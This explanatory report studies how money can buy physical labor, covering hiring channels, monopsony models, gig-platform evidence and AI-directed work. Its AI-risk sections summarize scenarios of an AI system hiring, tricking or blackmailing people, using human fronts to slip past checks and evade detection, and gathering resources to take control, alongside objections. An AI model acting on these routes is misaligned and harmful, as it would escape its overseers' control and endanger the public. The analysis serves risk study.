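# Labor markets as a route from money to physical action

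## What it means to turn money into physical work

A labor market brings together people who need work done and people who will do it for pay. Economists mostly study its effects on wages and employment, but it also lets anyone with money change the physical world without doing the work themselves. Suppose someone wants a bedroom painted by Friday. On Monday they message a painter, agree on a price and pay a deposit, and by Friday the walls are a different color. The buyer paid for the use of the painter's tools and skills, so they did not need to own a ladder, brushes, dust sheets or a van, or know how to fill a crack properly. They could even have been in another country, provided somebody could let the painter in.

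Someone who pays to have a bedroom painted still needs the room, the right to have it painted, a description of the job that a stranger could follow, and some way of checking the result. These requirements seem trivial for a bedroom, but they are harder to meet when the job is building a factory, or when the buyer is an AI system with access to funds and no body. The AI case has drawn writers on AI risk to the subject.

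### Redirecting what already exists

The painter already had a van and skills that took years to learn before the buyer got in touch, so the money only changed where the painter worked that week. But if a buyer wants more computer chips or electricity than existing plants can deliver, somebody has to build another plant. In Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that companies such as TSMC and Intel spend billions of dollars on a single chip factory.

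This contrast is easy to overstate. Buyers can redirect chips as well as people, and Holden Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a customer generally doesn't have to show up anywhere to rent server time from Amazon. The supply of workers is also slow to grow, since raising a new adult takes about two decades, longer than building most power plants. In the short run, all of these markets reallocate a roughly fixed stock among buyers. Labor has two advantages here. Some workers are free at any given moment, in the evenings or between jobs, and people are general-purpose, so someone who painted on Monday can carry boxes on Tuesday.

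Hiring a worker doesn't always provide the tools the job requires. A painter brings their own brushes, but the truck that lifts a lineworker to a power cable usually belongs to the utility. Lee stresses that the people who maintain pipelines, ports and fiber optic cables depend on sophisticated equipment as well as specialized skill. A buyer who hires one of them away gets the skill but not the equipment. For that kind of work, the buyer has to hire the whole firm or buy the machinery, and buying the machinery again means waiting for a factory.

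### Five measures of liquidity

In finance, an asset is liquid if its owner can sell a lot of it quickly without moving the price. The same idea applies to spending, where liquidity means how quickly and cheaply a buyer can turn money into a given thing, and in what quantity. A buyer who can hire one painter tomorrow may be unable to hire five hundred this month, so this report uses five measures of liquidity instead of a single score.

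- Delay is the time from the decision to spend until the work starts. A job that nobody takes has no delay to record, so delay only makes sense next to the fill rate, the share of posted jobs for which a worker turns up.
- Price impact is how much a buyer's own purchases push up the price that buyer pays.
- Quantity available is the amount of labor left for one buyer at a given wage after all other employers have hired. Economists call it residual supply.
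- Range of tasks is the variety of work that the money can buy. It covers painting easily, rewiring only where a licensed electrician will come, and the repair of a chip-making machine hardly at all.
- Checks on the buyer are whatever other people look into before they accept the buyer's money, such as identity, credit, permits or the purpose of the job.

Price impact can be larger than it looks. Suppose ten painters in a town are free this week at $40 an hour, but a buyer wants fifty. The other forty are booked and will break their bookings only for $60 an hour. If the first ten hear about this and ask for the same rate, the hourly bill rises from $400 for ten painters to $3,000 for fifty. The forty extra painters therefore add $2,600 an hour, or $65 each, although each is paid only $60.

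The measures also trade off against one another. Paying more shortens the delay, up to a point. Submitting to more checks widens the range of tasks, because people who do licensed or dangerous work tend to ask more questions. Checks matter little to ordinary buyers, since a householder passes most of them without noticing, but for a buyer with no legal identity they might matter more than the other four measures combined.

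### Four ways to hire

A buyer can get work done through a gig platform (a website or app that matches buyers with people who work by the task), an independent contractor, a staffing firm or direct hiring. The usual arrangements look like this, with plenty of exceptions.

| Channel | Who employs the worker | Who supervises | Who vets the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gig platform | Usually nobody; the worker is self-employed | The buyer, through the task description, with ratings as discipline | The platform, mainly through account and payment details |
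| Independent contractor | The contractor, who may also have a crew | The contractor | The contractor, by judgment and often by a visit |
| Staffing firm | The firm | The client, day to day | The firm, before it sends anyone |
| Direct hire | The buyer | The buyer | Tax offices, banks and insurers, and the applicants themselves |

Gig platforms tend to offer the shortest delay and the lightest checks, for jobs that fit into a few hours and a few lines of instructions. A contractor costs more and asks more, and in return takes over the part of the job that the buyer doesn't understand. Staffing firms are good for quantity, since one contract can bring dozens of people, but the client is supposed to tell those people what to do once they arrive. A buyer who cannot be on site would have to hire a supervisor too. Direct hire reaches the widest range of tasks and involves the most paperwork. (Who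 answers in law when something goes wrong also varies by channel.)

Buyers can hire through several layers of intermediaries. A general contractor may bring in subcontractors, who take laborers from a staffing firm, and the laborers may never learn who the original buyer is. The buyer then has to satisfy only the general contractor.

Counts of the channels are rough, and the categories overlap. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found 11.9 million people working mainly as independent contractors in July 2023, or 7.4 percent of everyone employed. In the same household survey, under 1 percent worked for temporary help agencies, though the agencies' payroll records usually show two to three million workers. The bureau's count of platform workers is older. It found 1.6 million in May 2017, about 1 percent of the employed, including people whose tasks were entirely online. Most other American workers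 are direct hires. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people worldwide do online gig work. The wide range suggests that the data are poor, and because these people work at screens, the figure is a poor guide to how many would do physical work such as painting a room.

### The argument from AI risk

People who worry about AI often meet the objection that software cannot do much physical harm because it has no body. Hiring is one of their answers. Laid out in steps, it goes:

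1. An AI system can hold money, or control money that belongs to someone else.
2. Whoever controls money can hire people.
3. People can do nearly any physical task.
4. So the lack of a body is only a weak limit on what an AI system can do in the physical world.

A reader commenting on Lee's article at Understanding AI wrote that they could earn money in a remote job today and use it to "hire people to perform real-world actions in cities I'll never visit." If a person can do this without being there in person, it is hard to see why software with the same skills and bank access could not.

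The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a related but more ambitious argument. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the book's sixth chapter for an online reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. One is economic productivity, which would earn the money to pay for the attempt. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reduces the chapter to the premise that an early superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. Hacking and persuasion are also on the list, so Bostrom's case would still hold if hiring turned out to be difficult.

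Karnofsky assumes AI systems that are about as capable as people, not superintelligent, but very numerous, because the computing power that trained the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. These copies could earn money through research and trading, recruit human allies and operate robots remotely. A footnote says that an AI system could sign a contract digitally and wire the funds, or leave the purchase to a human ally. The allies also rent servers and acquire property in their own names, acting as the human fronts described above, who get a buyer past the checks. According to Karnofsky, this would make it very hard for the authorities to detect what was going on.

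In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that an AI system could get outside help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking," and they compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology lab. If that's right, the quantity of labor and its price impact don't matter, because two salaries are too little to move a market. All that matters is whether the right two people would do the work and what they would ask before doing it.

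*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the reasoning to AI agents, which are AI systems that act with limited human supervision. It argues that an agent that hires a person gains everything that person can physically do, from driving a car to dealing with other people face to face. RentAHuman is a marketplace for such hiring, where AI agents can book and pay people. Joe Wilkins covered its launch in *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*.

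### Where the doubts fall

The safest step seems to be that an AI system can obtain money, at least in modest sums. Joal Stein's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes an experimental system called Terminal of Truth that accidentally became a millionaire when cryptocurrency traders created a token based on its social media posts. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* mentions AI systems that have persuaded people to give them a lot of money, though it adds that they aren't good at it yet. The system doesn't need to legally own the money, only to be able to direct how it is spent. This step is less certain for very large sums. When members of the *Superintelligence 8* reading group imagined a trading system that gathered a big share of the world's wealth, one of them answered that governments would close the stock markets before tolerating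 it.

Developers could also deny an AI system access to payment tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that software can have serious effects without a body, but says the physical consequences depend on which actions its interfaces permit. The commenter with the remote job anticipated a ban on AI spending but doubted that it would last, given the economic pressure against it. Monitoring is a less drastic option. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) suggests that cheap language models could read other AI systems' outputs and emails for signs of malice. Kraus doesn't discuss hiring, but this kind of monitor would check the buyer before any worker or platform hears about the job.

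Lee disputes that hiring people is enough to get big things done. Lee argues that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI system would start with none of them. In Lee's view, it would need co-conspirators who help for months or years and keep the secret from their friends and families, and Lee finds it hard to imagine software inspiring that kind of loyalty. This seems too strong as an objection to hiring in general, since the painter doesn't need to know why the room must be blue. Another of Lee's readers made a similar point about warehouse staff, who follow the computer's packing instructions and would not notice if someone else had taken over the computer.

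Lee makes a better argument in the same comment thread, in reply to Karnofsky's claim that AI systems could build enough military equipment to overpower civilization. Lee supposes that an AI system has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers. It would still need a permit for a large factory almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Recruits would work out that they were building killer robots, and some would report it. A deserted island would avoid the officials, but it would have no port or airport, and building those might take years. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms but not the heavy equipment for a global war. In this scenario money is practically unlimited and the price of labor hardly matters, but the plan fails because of checks, delays and a shortage of people with the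 right skills who will keep quiet.

Some delays have nothing to do with finding workers. When a reader of a different article at Understanding AI suggested that an AI system could pay or persuade people "to be its hands," Lee answered that a million fast AI systems could design a rocket much sooner than human engineers could, but somebody would still have to build and test it, and those steps can only be sped up so much. Lee rejected the objection that enough computing power could in principle replace the tests with simulations, arguing that only a physical test can show whether a simulation has left out something important. A reader answered that past data can show this too, and that engineers don't build test skyscrapers to check whether they will stand. Lee and the reader are probably each right about different products.

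Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, takes a middle position. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he expects that the inability to act physically will at some point hold superintelligent systems back, and that they will respond by investing heavily in robots. Unskilled workers coached by AI may be an intermediate step, which would make hiring people a temporary way around the limit until the robots are ready.

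The two sides disagree more about how many people an AI system would need to hire than about whether it could hire them. Lee concedes that an AI system might trick someone into making a virus in an existing lab, but objects that it would still need living people to keep its data centers running. Yudkowsky and Soares picture a couple of assistants, while Lee pictures the workforce of an arms industry. Somewhere between those sizes, a buyer would start to run short of willing workers, or someone would ask what the work was for. A buyer could presumably hire many more house painters than missile engineers before that happened.

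## What economic theory and models predict

In standard economic theory, whether a buyer can find workers at the going rate or starts pushing that rate up depends mostly on how big the buyer is compared with the market. Labor can therefore look almost unlimited to one buyer and scarce to another on the same day.

### Small buyers and large ones

In a simple model, a buyer hires in a market where every worker sees every job, all jobs pay the same wage, and workers care only about pay. When the wage rises by 1 percent, people offer a bit more work, because some take extra shifts and others come out of retirement. The percentage increase in work offered is the market's labor supply elasticity, E. The other employers respond to the same 1 percent rise by cutting their staff by d percent. The buyer can hire both the new labor and the labor that the other employers let go.

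If S is all the labor on offer and D is what the other employers hire, the residual supply left for the buyer is R = S − D. After a 1 percent raise:

1. The labor on offer grows by E percent of S.
2. The other employers' staff shrinks by d percent of D.
3. The buyer can therefore hire (E·S + d·D)/100 more workers.
4. As a percentage of the buyer's present staff R, that is E·S/R + d·D/R.

The buyer's share of the market is s = R/S, so S/R equals 1/s and D/R equals (1 − s)/s. This gives the elasticity of residual supply, e:

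e = E/s + ((1 − s)/s)·d

This example uses illustrative values of E = 0.3 and d = 0.5 in a market of one million workers who earn $20 an hour. A buyer who employs 1,000 of them has a share of 0.1 percent, and e is about 800. To hire 10 percent more people, this buyer has to raise pay by about 0.01 percent, or a quarter of a cent an hour. A buyer who employs 300,000 has a share of 30 percent, and e is only about 2.2. To hire 10 percent more people, this buyer has to raise pay by about 4.6 percent, or 92 cents an hour. Of the 30,000 people who join, about 14,000 are new to the market and 16,000 leave other employers.

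| Buyer's share of the market | e | Pay rise needed to hire 10% more | Cost of one more worker, above the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 80 | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 7.5 | 1.3% | 13% |
| 30% | 2.2 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 50% | 1.1 | 9.1% | 91% |

The last column is 1/e. It is much larger than the pay rise because everyone already on the payroll also gets the raise, as the first ten painters did.

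Part of the contrast comes from the buyers' sizes. Ten percent is 100 people for the small buyer and 30,000 for the large one, and each additional worker raises the wage by roughly the same tiny amount for both. The large buyer pays more because it hires many more workers and has to give the raise to many more people.

An AI system with funds and no staff would start from a share of zero. The formula applies only to small changes in an existing workforce, but the same assumptions can be used to calculate the pay increase needed for larger changes if E and d stay constant. To hire a number of people equal to 0.1 percent of the existing workforce, a newcomer has to raise pay by about 0.1 percent. Hiring the equivalent of 10 percent requires a raise of about 13 percent, and 30 percent requires about 47 percent.

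These results depend heavily on other employers giving up workers. If those employers keep all their workers, d is zero and the formula reduces to E/s, a special case that Caldwell, Dube and Naidu discuss in *Monopsony Makes it Big* (2026). A buyer with 30 percent of the market would then have to pay 10 percent more to get 10 percent more workers.

They also depend on what counts as the market. *Labor Market Power* (Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey, 2022) defines it as one industry within one commuting zone, a group of counties around a place where people work. The average American market defined this way has more than a hundred firms, but weighted by payroll, these markets are about as concentrated as if each had nine equal firms. Someone who hires 0.1 percent of the country's roofers for a single site might be hiring a third of the roofers nearby. If the work can be done anywhere, an AI system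 could stay a small employer in every market by hiring a few people in each of a thousand cities, but that wouldn't help it build one large factory.

### When workers don't come for a cent more

In the imaginary market, an employer with a 0.1 percent share would lose its whole staff if it cut pay by an eighth of a percent. Real employers can cut pay by more than that and keep nearly everyone. Most estimates of the labor supply elasticity that a single employer faces fall between 1 and 4. Employers can therefore set pay, because few workers come or go when it changes, and economists call this monopsony power. Even a small firm among hundreds can have it, although the word suggests a single employer.

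Economists usually treat monopsony power as an advantage for employers, who can pay workers less than their work brings in. But it is a disadvantage for an employer who needs to hire quickly, because workers who don't quit over a small pay cut are also unlikely to switch jobs for a small raise.

Caldwell and colleagues trace monopsony power to three sources: an employer's large share of the market, workers' tastes for things like a short commute or a boss they like, and search, because workers can't take jobs they haven't heard of. The formula covers only the first, though workers' tastes are probably the biggest source.

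In a simple search model, an employer can't fully make up for being unknown to workers by paying more. Employers send offers to random workers, and each worker takes the best-paid offer they receive. The chance that a worker accepts a given offer is exp(−λ(1 − F)), where λ is the average number of rival offers per worker and F is the share of offers that pay less. If λ is 2, the worst-paying employer still gets about 14 percent of the people it reaches, because they have no other offers. An employer in the middle gets 37 percent. The best-paying employer gets everyone it reaches, so raising pay further wouldn't bring in more workers. To hire more, it has to reach more people, through job ads, recruiters or an account on another platform.

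Berger and colleagues combine workers' reluctance to move with the effect of size. In their model the elasticity that an employer faces is

1 / ((1 − s)/η + s/θ)

where s is the employer's share of local payroll, η measures how readily workers move between employers in the same market, and θ how readily they move between markets. They find that very small firms face an elasticity of about ten. With η = 10, and an illustrative 0.5 for θ, the buyer with a 0.1 percent share has to raise pay by about 1 percent to hire 10 percent more people, where the frictionless formula gave 0.01 percent. The buyer with a 30 percent share has to raise it by 6.7 percent, up from 4.6. Friction therefore hurts the small buyer far more in relative terms, though 1 percent is still not much to pay. At an elasticity of 2, which is nearer the middle of the direct estimates, the same step would cost 5 percent even for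 a small buyer.

Rival employers might also match a newcomer's offers to their workers. In the textbook model, an employer facing a labor supply elasticity of 2 pays its workers two-thirds of what the last one hired brings in. It could therefore raise that worker's pay by up to half without losing money on them.

A buyer could reduce its price impact by paying each person the least they would accept. For the fifty painters, this would cut the hourly bill from $3,000 to $2,800. But the buyer would have to know each painter's minimum, and the painters have an incentive to exaggerate it. A reader commenting on Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suspects that even a superintelligence would find it hard to learn these minimums. The reader argues that it could work out what resources go into a table, but that finding out what would get a particular person to drive for Uber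 or dig trenches is a different kind of problem.

### Why firms exist

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when markets can coordinate work through prices. His answer, as *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) summarizes it, was that a firm forms when organizing a job internally costs less than arranging it through a market. Someone who buys labor job by job has to find out the price, negotiate a contract and enforce it each time, while an employer settles the terms once and then tells people what to do.

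Oliver Williamson later studied which jobs belong inside a firm by looking at how specialized the necessary investments are, how hard the work is to specify and monitor, and how often the job comes up. Suppose a buyer has an unusual machine that takes three months to learn. Once a contractor has learned it, nobody else can run it, so the contractor can threaten to leave unless the fee doubles. The buyer can also cut the fee, because the new skill is worthless anywhere else. Economists call this hold-up. If both people expect it, the contractor may never learn the machine. A long-term job with agreed pay reduces the problem, as does any arrangement in which both people lose something if the deal breaks down.

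These problems are rare in house painting, because the next customer wants the same skills, but common with custom factory equipment. A buyer can therefore find plenty of people at a posted wage and still be unable to get a specialized job done by the hour.

Even ordinary jobs can go wrong when the buyer can't see how much effort the worker puts in. A contractor insulating the inside of a wall may work slowly if paid by the hour, or leave out some of the insulation if paid by the job, which the buyer won't discover until winter. Firms deal with this by supervising people, promoting good workers and sometimes paying more than they need to, so that workers want to keep their jobs. In one study that Caldwell and colleagues cite, fewer workers left and productivity rose after a large warehousing firm raised its starting wage. The threat of dismissal matters much less to someone hired for an afternoon,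 although a bad rating might make it harder for them to get future work.

The wage is only part of the cost of a finished job. If a task costs $100, an inspection costs $20 and one attempt in five fails, each good result costs $150 on average. A buyer who can't visit the site may pay more for inspection or miss more of the failures.

### What AI agents could make cheaper

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do much of the work of arranging and overseeing a transaction. Learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance mostly involve reading and writing, which software can do at very low cost. In one of their examples, a broken sink, an agent could diagnose the fault, find the parts, choose a plumber and book the visit, but a person would still do the repair.

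An agent can also request dozens of quotes at once, follow up on each and keep trying after failures that would make a person give up. This saves a householder an evening, and it means an AI system hiring people does not need human staff to run the process.

Two of the other possibilities that Shahidi and colleagues raise are directly relevant to price impact. The first is anonymity. Disney hid its identity when it bought the land for Walt Disney World so that the owners couldn't raise their prices. An agent that hires under many names might similarly keep the first ten painters from learning that someone is desperate for forty more. But anonymity wouldn't increase the number of painters, and the other forty would still want $60.

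The second is that agents could learn what people want from plain descriptions. In a study by Gili Rusak and colleagues, workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, described the tasks they liked. One of them refused anything that paid less than $10 an hour. A language model could then rank the available tasks for each worker. This is some evidence that people's minimum pay would not be hard to discover, but these workers were describing their preferences to a system meant to find them suitable work. They might be less candid with a buyer who could use the answer to pay them less.

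*The Coasean Singularity?* mostly analyzes agents that don't exist yet, and it discusses what could go wrong. AI has already made job applications so easy to write that many firms receive several times as many as before, which makes it harder to choose among them. Job offers could multiply in the same way. If every buyer's agent messages every plumber in town, plumbers will ignore most of the messages, and platforms may start charging to send them or requiring proof of identity. The paper doesn't settle who should pay when an agent causes harm.

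Researchers disagree about what cheaper transactions would do to firms. *The Headless Firm* (2026) expects more work to move into markets, but unevenly, because specialized systems that are costly to replace would still hold parts of a business together. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents could also cut the cost of coordination inside a firm, which would let firms grow larger and enter new industries. Both could happen at once. A buyer with money benefits either way, by hiring contractors more cheaply or by running a larger company of its own. (Whether hired strangers can finish a long project together is a separate question.)

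Better agents would do much less about scarcity than about the difficulty of finding and hiring people. They could bring a small buyer closer to the frictionless market, where a tiny raise attracts plenty of workers. But the buyer with 30 percent of the market has to pay 4.6 percent more even when finding and hiring people costs nothing. That increase shrinks only if more people offer their labor or the buyer needs fewer workers.

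### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide a future industrial boom into three stages: AI-directed human labor, fully automated robot factories and, eventually, nanotechnology. They consider how much more people could produce in the first stage, when workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones while an AI system watches and advises them in real time. The same system could reorganize whole factories and adjust the plans of large projects as people worked.

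Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organizations and 2 for additional manual workers, then round the product down from 12 because the inputs are so uncertain.

The factor for better workers is based on the gap between average workers and the best. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above average performed 1.2 times as well as an average one. If performance follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above average performs 1.6 times as well, and the figure from a similar study is 1.9. Only about one worker in 740 is that good. Advice through an earpiece could teach technique and prevent mistakes, but it can't supply strength or years of practice. Davidson and Hadshar also note that American laborers earn $13 to $26 an hour.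 This range is weaker evidence of a gap in performance, since under monopsony two equally good workers can earn different wages.

The researcher David Manheim objected that assuming a bell curve rules out from the start the possibility that a few workers are many times better than the rest. He added that most studies measure kinds of performance that can't vary so widely. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, replied that the studies he had seen normally do find a bell curve, even when they measure output objectively. The clear exceptions are elite knowledge jobs. Todd agreed that the studies might miss some effects, such as a worker's influence on team morale.

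A footnote elsewhere in the research note gives Manheim some support. It cites a study in which workers one, two and three standard deviations above the median are worth 2, 7 and 25 times as much in dollars as the median worker. But Todd's answer seems more convincing for most manual work, because one worker can't stack boxes 25 times faster than another. Even if such workers exist, AI direction could spread only the part of their advantage that other people can learn.

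The factor of 3 for better-run organizations seems harder to defend. Davidson and Hadshar say that top firms are about three times as productive as the average one, and three papers on the spread between firms imply gains of 1.7 to 3.7 times. But part of that gap may come from equipment. A furniture workshop with a computer-controlled saw may make three times as many chairs as one with hand tools, even if both are equally well run. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by moving firms up two standard deviations instead of three, because AI without advanced robots would improve equipment less, but the size of that adjustment is a guess. Part of the gap may also be measurement error, since Caldwell and colleagues report that estimates of how firms turn inputs into output are often quite sensitive to modeling choices.

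Machines also limit total output. American manufacturing has about $2 of physical capital for every $1 of value it adds in a year. If output rose tenfold with the same equipment, each dollar of equipment would have to yield almost $5 a year instead of 50 cents. Longer hours would help, because a plant that runs 40 hours a week could run more than four times as long with enough staff. There is less room to economize on materials. Good management can reduce waste, but making ten times as many chairs takes nearly ten times as much wood, and the sawmills, trucks and power stations would have to handle the increase.

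The last factor assumes that the number of manual workers could double as AI takes over office jobs. Higher pay alone would not easily achieve this, because at the illustrative E of 0.3, pay would have to rise about tenfold to double the labor supply. Davidson and Hadshar instead rely on office employers laying off people they no longer need. One reader objected that manual workers far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so there are too few office workers to double the manual workforce. Many of those who lost office jobs might also prefer to live on benefits. Subsistence farmers could move into factories, but someone would have to supply tractors to replace them on the farms.

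The factors for workers and firms may also double count some gains, since the best firms are the best partly because they attract good workers and train them well. If the factors didn't overlap, the low ends of the two ranges (1.5 and 1.7) with no additional workers would give a gain of about 2.6 times, and the high ends with a doubled workforce would give about 15. A gain of two or three times seems more plausible than ten, at least until the economy has built more equipment.

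Even if AI direction only doubled each person's productivity, a large buyer would gain a lot, though a buyer who needs two people would gain much less. The newcomer in the earlier example wanted as many people as 30 percent of the existing workforce and had to raise pay by 47 percent. If each person were twice as productive, it could hire half as many, and the pay rise would fall to about 21 percent.

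### How soon robots might take over

The period in which AI directs human labor could be short. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, would quickly bring capable robots. A system that could do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to operate machinery. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they lacked the ability to see and think. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker could pay for itself in six weeks.

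One reader of Davidson and Hadshar thought it would be easier to take over an old factory and repurpose some drones than to talk a person through every movement. This may be right for repetitive factory work, but it is less convincing for repairs in an attic.

Even if a robot would pay for itself in six weeks, limited supply could keep buyers from getting one. According to Forethought, fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been made by 2025. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots might at first double in number in about a year. Growing from 100,000 to ten million would take almost seven doublings. Binder expects faster growth, with heavy investment raising annual production to tens of millions within a few years, but still thinks economic output would take several years to double. Doubling electricity generation alone would take about four years.

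In the meantime, demand for human workers could rise. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, and thinks more people would plausibly work in factories during the boom. An AI system trying to hire builders then would have to bid against everyone else hiring them.

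## How fast labor supply responds to demand

Gig platforms record every job a buyer posts, who takes it and for how much, so their records are useful for studying what happens when buyers want more work done. Most of the evidence from ordinary times comes from these platforms. It is fairly good for errands, rides and shifts in shops or warehouses, but poor for work that needs a license.

### Errands and day shifts

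TaskRabbit, a website where people pay others to do domestic tasks, is about the closest studied case to the bedroom painter. Cullen and Farronato (2021), in *Outsourcing Tasks Online*, studied why it grew faster in some cities than in others. In periods when demand doubled, workers did almost twice as many tasks, prices hardly rose, and the chance of finding a worker for a requested task fell only slightly.

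A count of completed tasks can't show by itself whether workers or buyers were in short supply. If a city completes more tasks in June than in May, more buyers may have come, or more workers may have signed up, or both. Cullen and Farronato separated these with a matching function, which relates the number of matches M to the number of buyers B and the number of workers W:

M = A · B^b · W^w

Here A measures how easily buyers and workers find each other. Matches grow by b percent when the number of buyers grows by 1 percent, and by w percent when the number of workers does. If b is close to 1 and w is close to 0, workers are plentiful and nearly every additional buyer finds one. With an illustrative b of 0.9, doubling the number of buyers would produce 87 percent more matches, and each buyer's chance of finding a worker would fall by about 7 percent. TaskRabbit roughly follows this pattern.

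Doubling both the buyers and the workers only doubled the matches, so b and w add up to about 1. Cullen and Farronato found this surprising because people often expect a bigger marketplace to work better. But a buyer in Denver can't hire a cleaner in Boston, so a national platform behaves like a collection of local ones.

The cities differed in A. Matching worked better where buyers and workers lived close together and where buyers asked for similar things. This is probably because workers in a dense city can fit in a second job with less travel, and a standard job takes less explaining. A buyer with an unusual task in a remote place will probably get worse results than average.

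*Outsourcing Tasks Online* appeared online in October 2020, so its data are at least six years old, and probably older, since economics papers take a long time to publish. TaskRabbit was also still expanding at the time, and may have had unusually many new workers who were eager for their first jobs.

More recent figures come from Timee, a Japanese app that fills single shifts in restaurants, shops and warehouses. *Nonparametric Estimation of Matching Efficiency and Elasticity in a Spot Gig Work* (Kanayama and Otani, 2024) covers the app from December 2019 to December 2023. The fill rate stayed at around 80 percent, even though posted shifts rose sharply after 2022. By the end of the period, the average active user was taking about 1.3 shifts a month.

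Kanayama and Otani also estimate a matching function, but let b and w change over time. For the country as a whole, b was between 0.7 and 1.1, so doubling the posted shifts with the same number of users would raise hires by 62 to 114 percent. In Tokyo, Osaka and Aichi, b was only 0.4 to 0.6 in each, so hires would rise by 32 to 52 percent and a fill rate of 80 percent would drop to between 53 and 61 percent. A buyer who needs everyone in one of these cities would therefore do much worse than one who can hire across the country.

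It is unclear how reliable the local figures are. Kanayama and Otani give no margins of error and don't say why the local estimates are lower. They count each user once a month, however many shifts that person takes, but they count every posting, which may make workers look less important than they are. They also don't estimate how pay changed. If businesses raised pay to keep the fill rate at 80 percent, workers were less readily available than they appear.

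The same pattern appears in ride-hailing. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) fits a similar function to 525 local markets of Lyft, an American company. The number of completed rides responds more to how many people open the app than to how many drivers are available. On all three platforms, then, somebody usually has time to meet extra demand.

### What one buyer gets for paying more

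On Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters post small tasks, such as labeling photographs, and people do them at a screen for a few cents or dollars each. A requester who raises pay a little attracts few extra workers, even though switching to a better-paid task takes only a few clicks. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) found that the labor supply elasticity one requester faces is about 0.1. A requester who cuts pay by 10 percent therefore loses only 1 percent of the workforce, as VoxEU's *Monopsony in online labour markets* explains. If the elasticity stayed constant, a requester who wanted 10 percent more workers would have to raise pay by about 160 percent.

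The effect of pay on labor supply is hard to measure because unpleasant tasks may pay more and still attract fewer people, which would make higher pay look ineffective. Dube and colleagues collected many task listings and used double machine learning to filter out differences in pay that reflect the tasks themselves. This method predicts both pay and workers' response from the other information about a task, then compares the differences that the predictions don't explain. The researchers also reanalyzed five experiments that had set pay at random, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the results. Both approaches gave elasticities of around 0.1.

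The TaskRabbit and Mechanical Turk studies measure different things. Cullen and Farronato studied how TaskRabbit's workers respond when many buyers together want more tasks done, and the response seems strong. Dube and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk's workers seem to hardly respond when one buyer changes its pay and the others don't.

Suppose thirty painters in a town have free afternoons. Thirty new customers could each hire one at the usual $40 an hour, so the market as a whole responds very well to demand. But if one customer offers $44 for a job that only three painters have heard of, the raise attracts almost nobody, because only those three can respond and they might all have accepted $40. A small buyer who wants more workers should therefore post more jobs in more places before raising pay. This fits the search model, in which higher pay can't fully make up for being unknown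 to workers.

An elasticity of 0.1 is probably too low for most physical work. A roofer choosing between two month-long jobs has far more reason to compare offers than someone who labels photographs for a few cents. Most estimates for conventional employers are between 1 and 4.

A driver who gets a raise from Uber can drive more hours overall or move hours to Uber from a competing platform. Caldwell and Oehlsen's *Outside Options and Labor Supply* uses randomized changes in Uber drivers' pay to compare the responses of drivers with and without access to a competitor. Access to one competitor nearly doubled the elasticity of labor supply to Uber, so nearly half of the response must have been hours moved from the competitor. Access also cut the implied markdown, the share of a worker's contribution that the firm keeps, from 68 percent to about 50 percent. In the textbook model, these markdowns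 correspond to elasticities of about 0.5 and 1.

### Who responds to higher pay

In 2014 a currency crisis gave Russians who were paid in dollars a very large raise at no extra cost to their customers. *The Ruble Collapse in an Online Marketplace* (Horton, 2021) studies a platform for remote work such as programming and graphic design, where all contracts are in dollars. A dollar cost about 33 rubles in the second week of 2014 and about 63 a year later, so a Russian worker could exchange the same dollar wage for nearly twice as many rubles.

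Horton compared Russians with workers from eight other countries over 61 weeks, leaving out Ukraine because the crisis affected it too. Between the second week of 2014 and the same week of 2015, the number of Russians who applied for at least one job rose from 623 to 1,480, and the number hired from 92 to 234. A 10 percent rise in the price of the dollar increased applications by about 14 percent, and the new applications succeeded as often as the old ones.

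Most of the extra labor came from newcomers. Among Russians who had been active before the collapse, a 10 percent rise in the dollar raised weekly hours by only about 1.6 percent. This makes sense, because someone who already works 35 hours a week can't add much. Applications followed the exchange rate closely, so the response took weeks.

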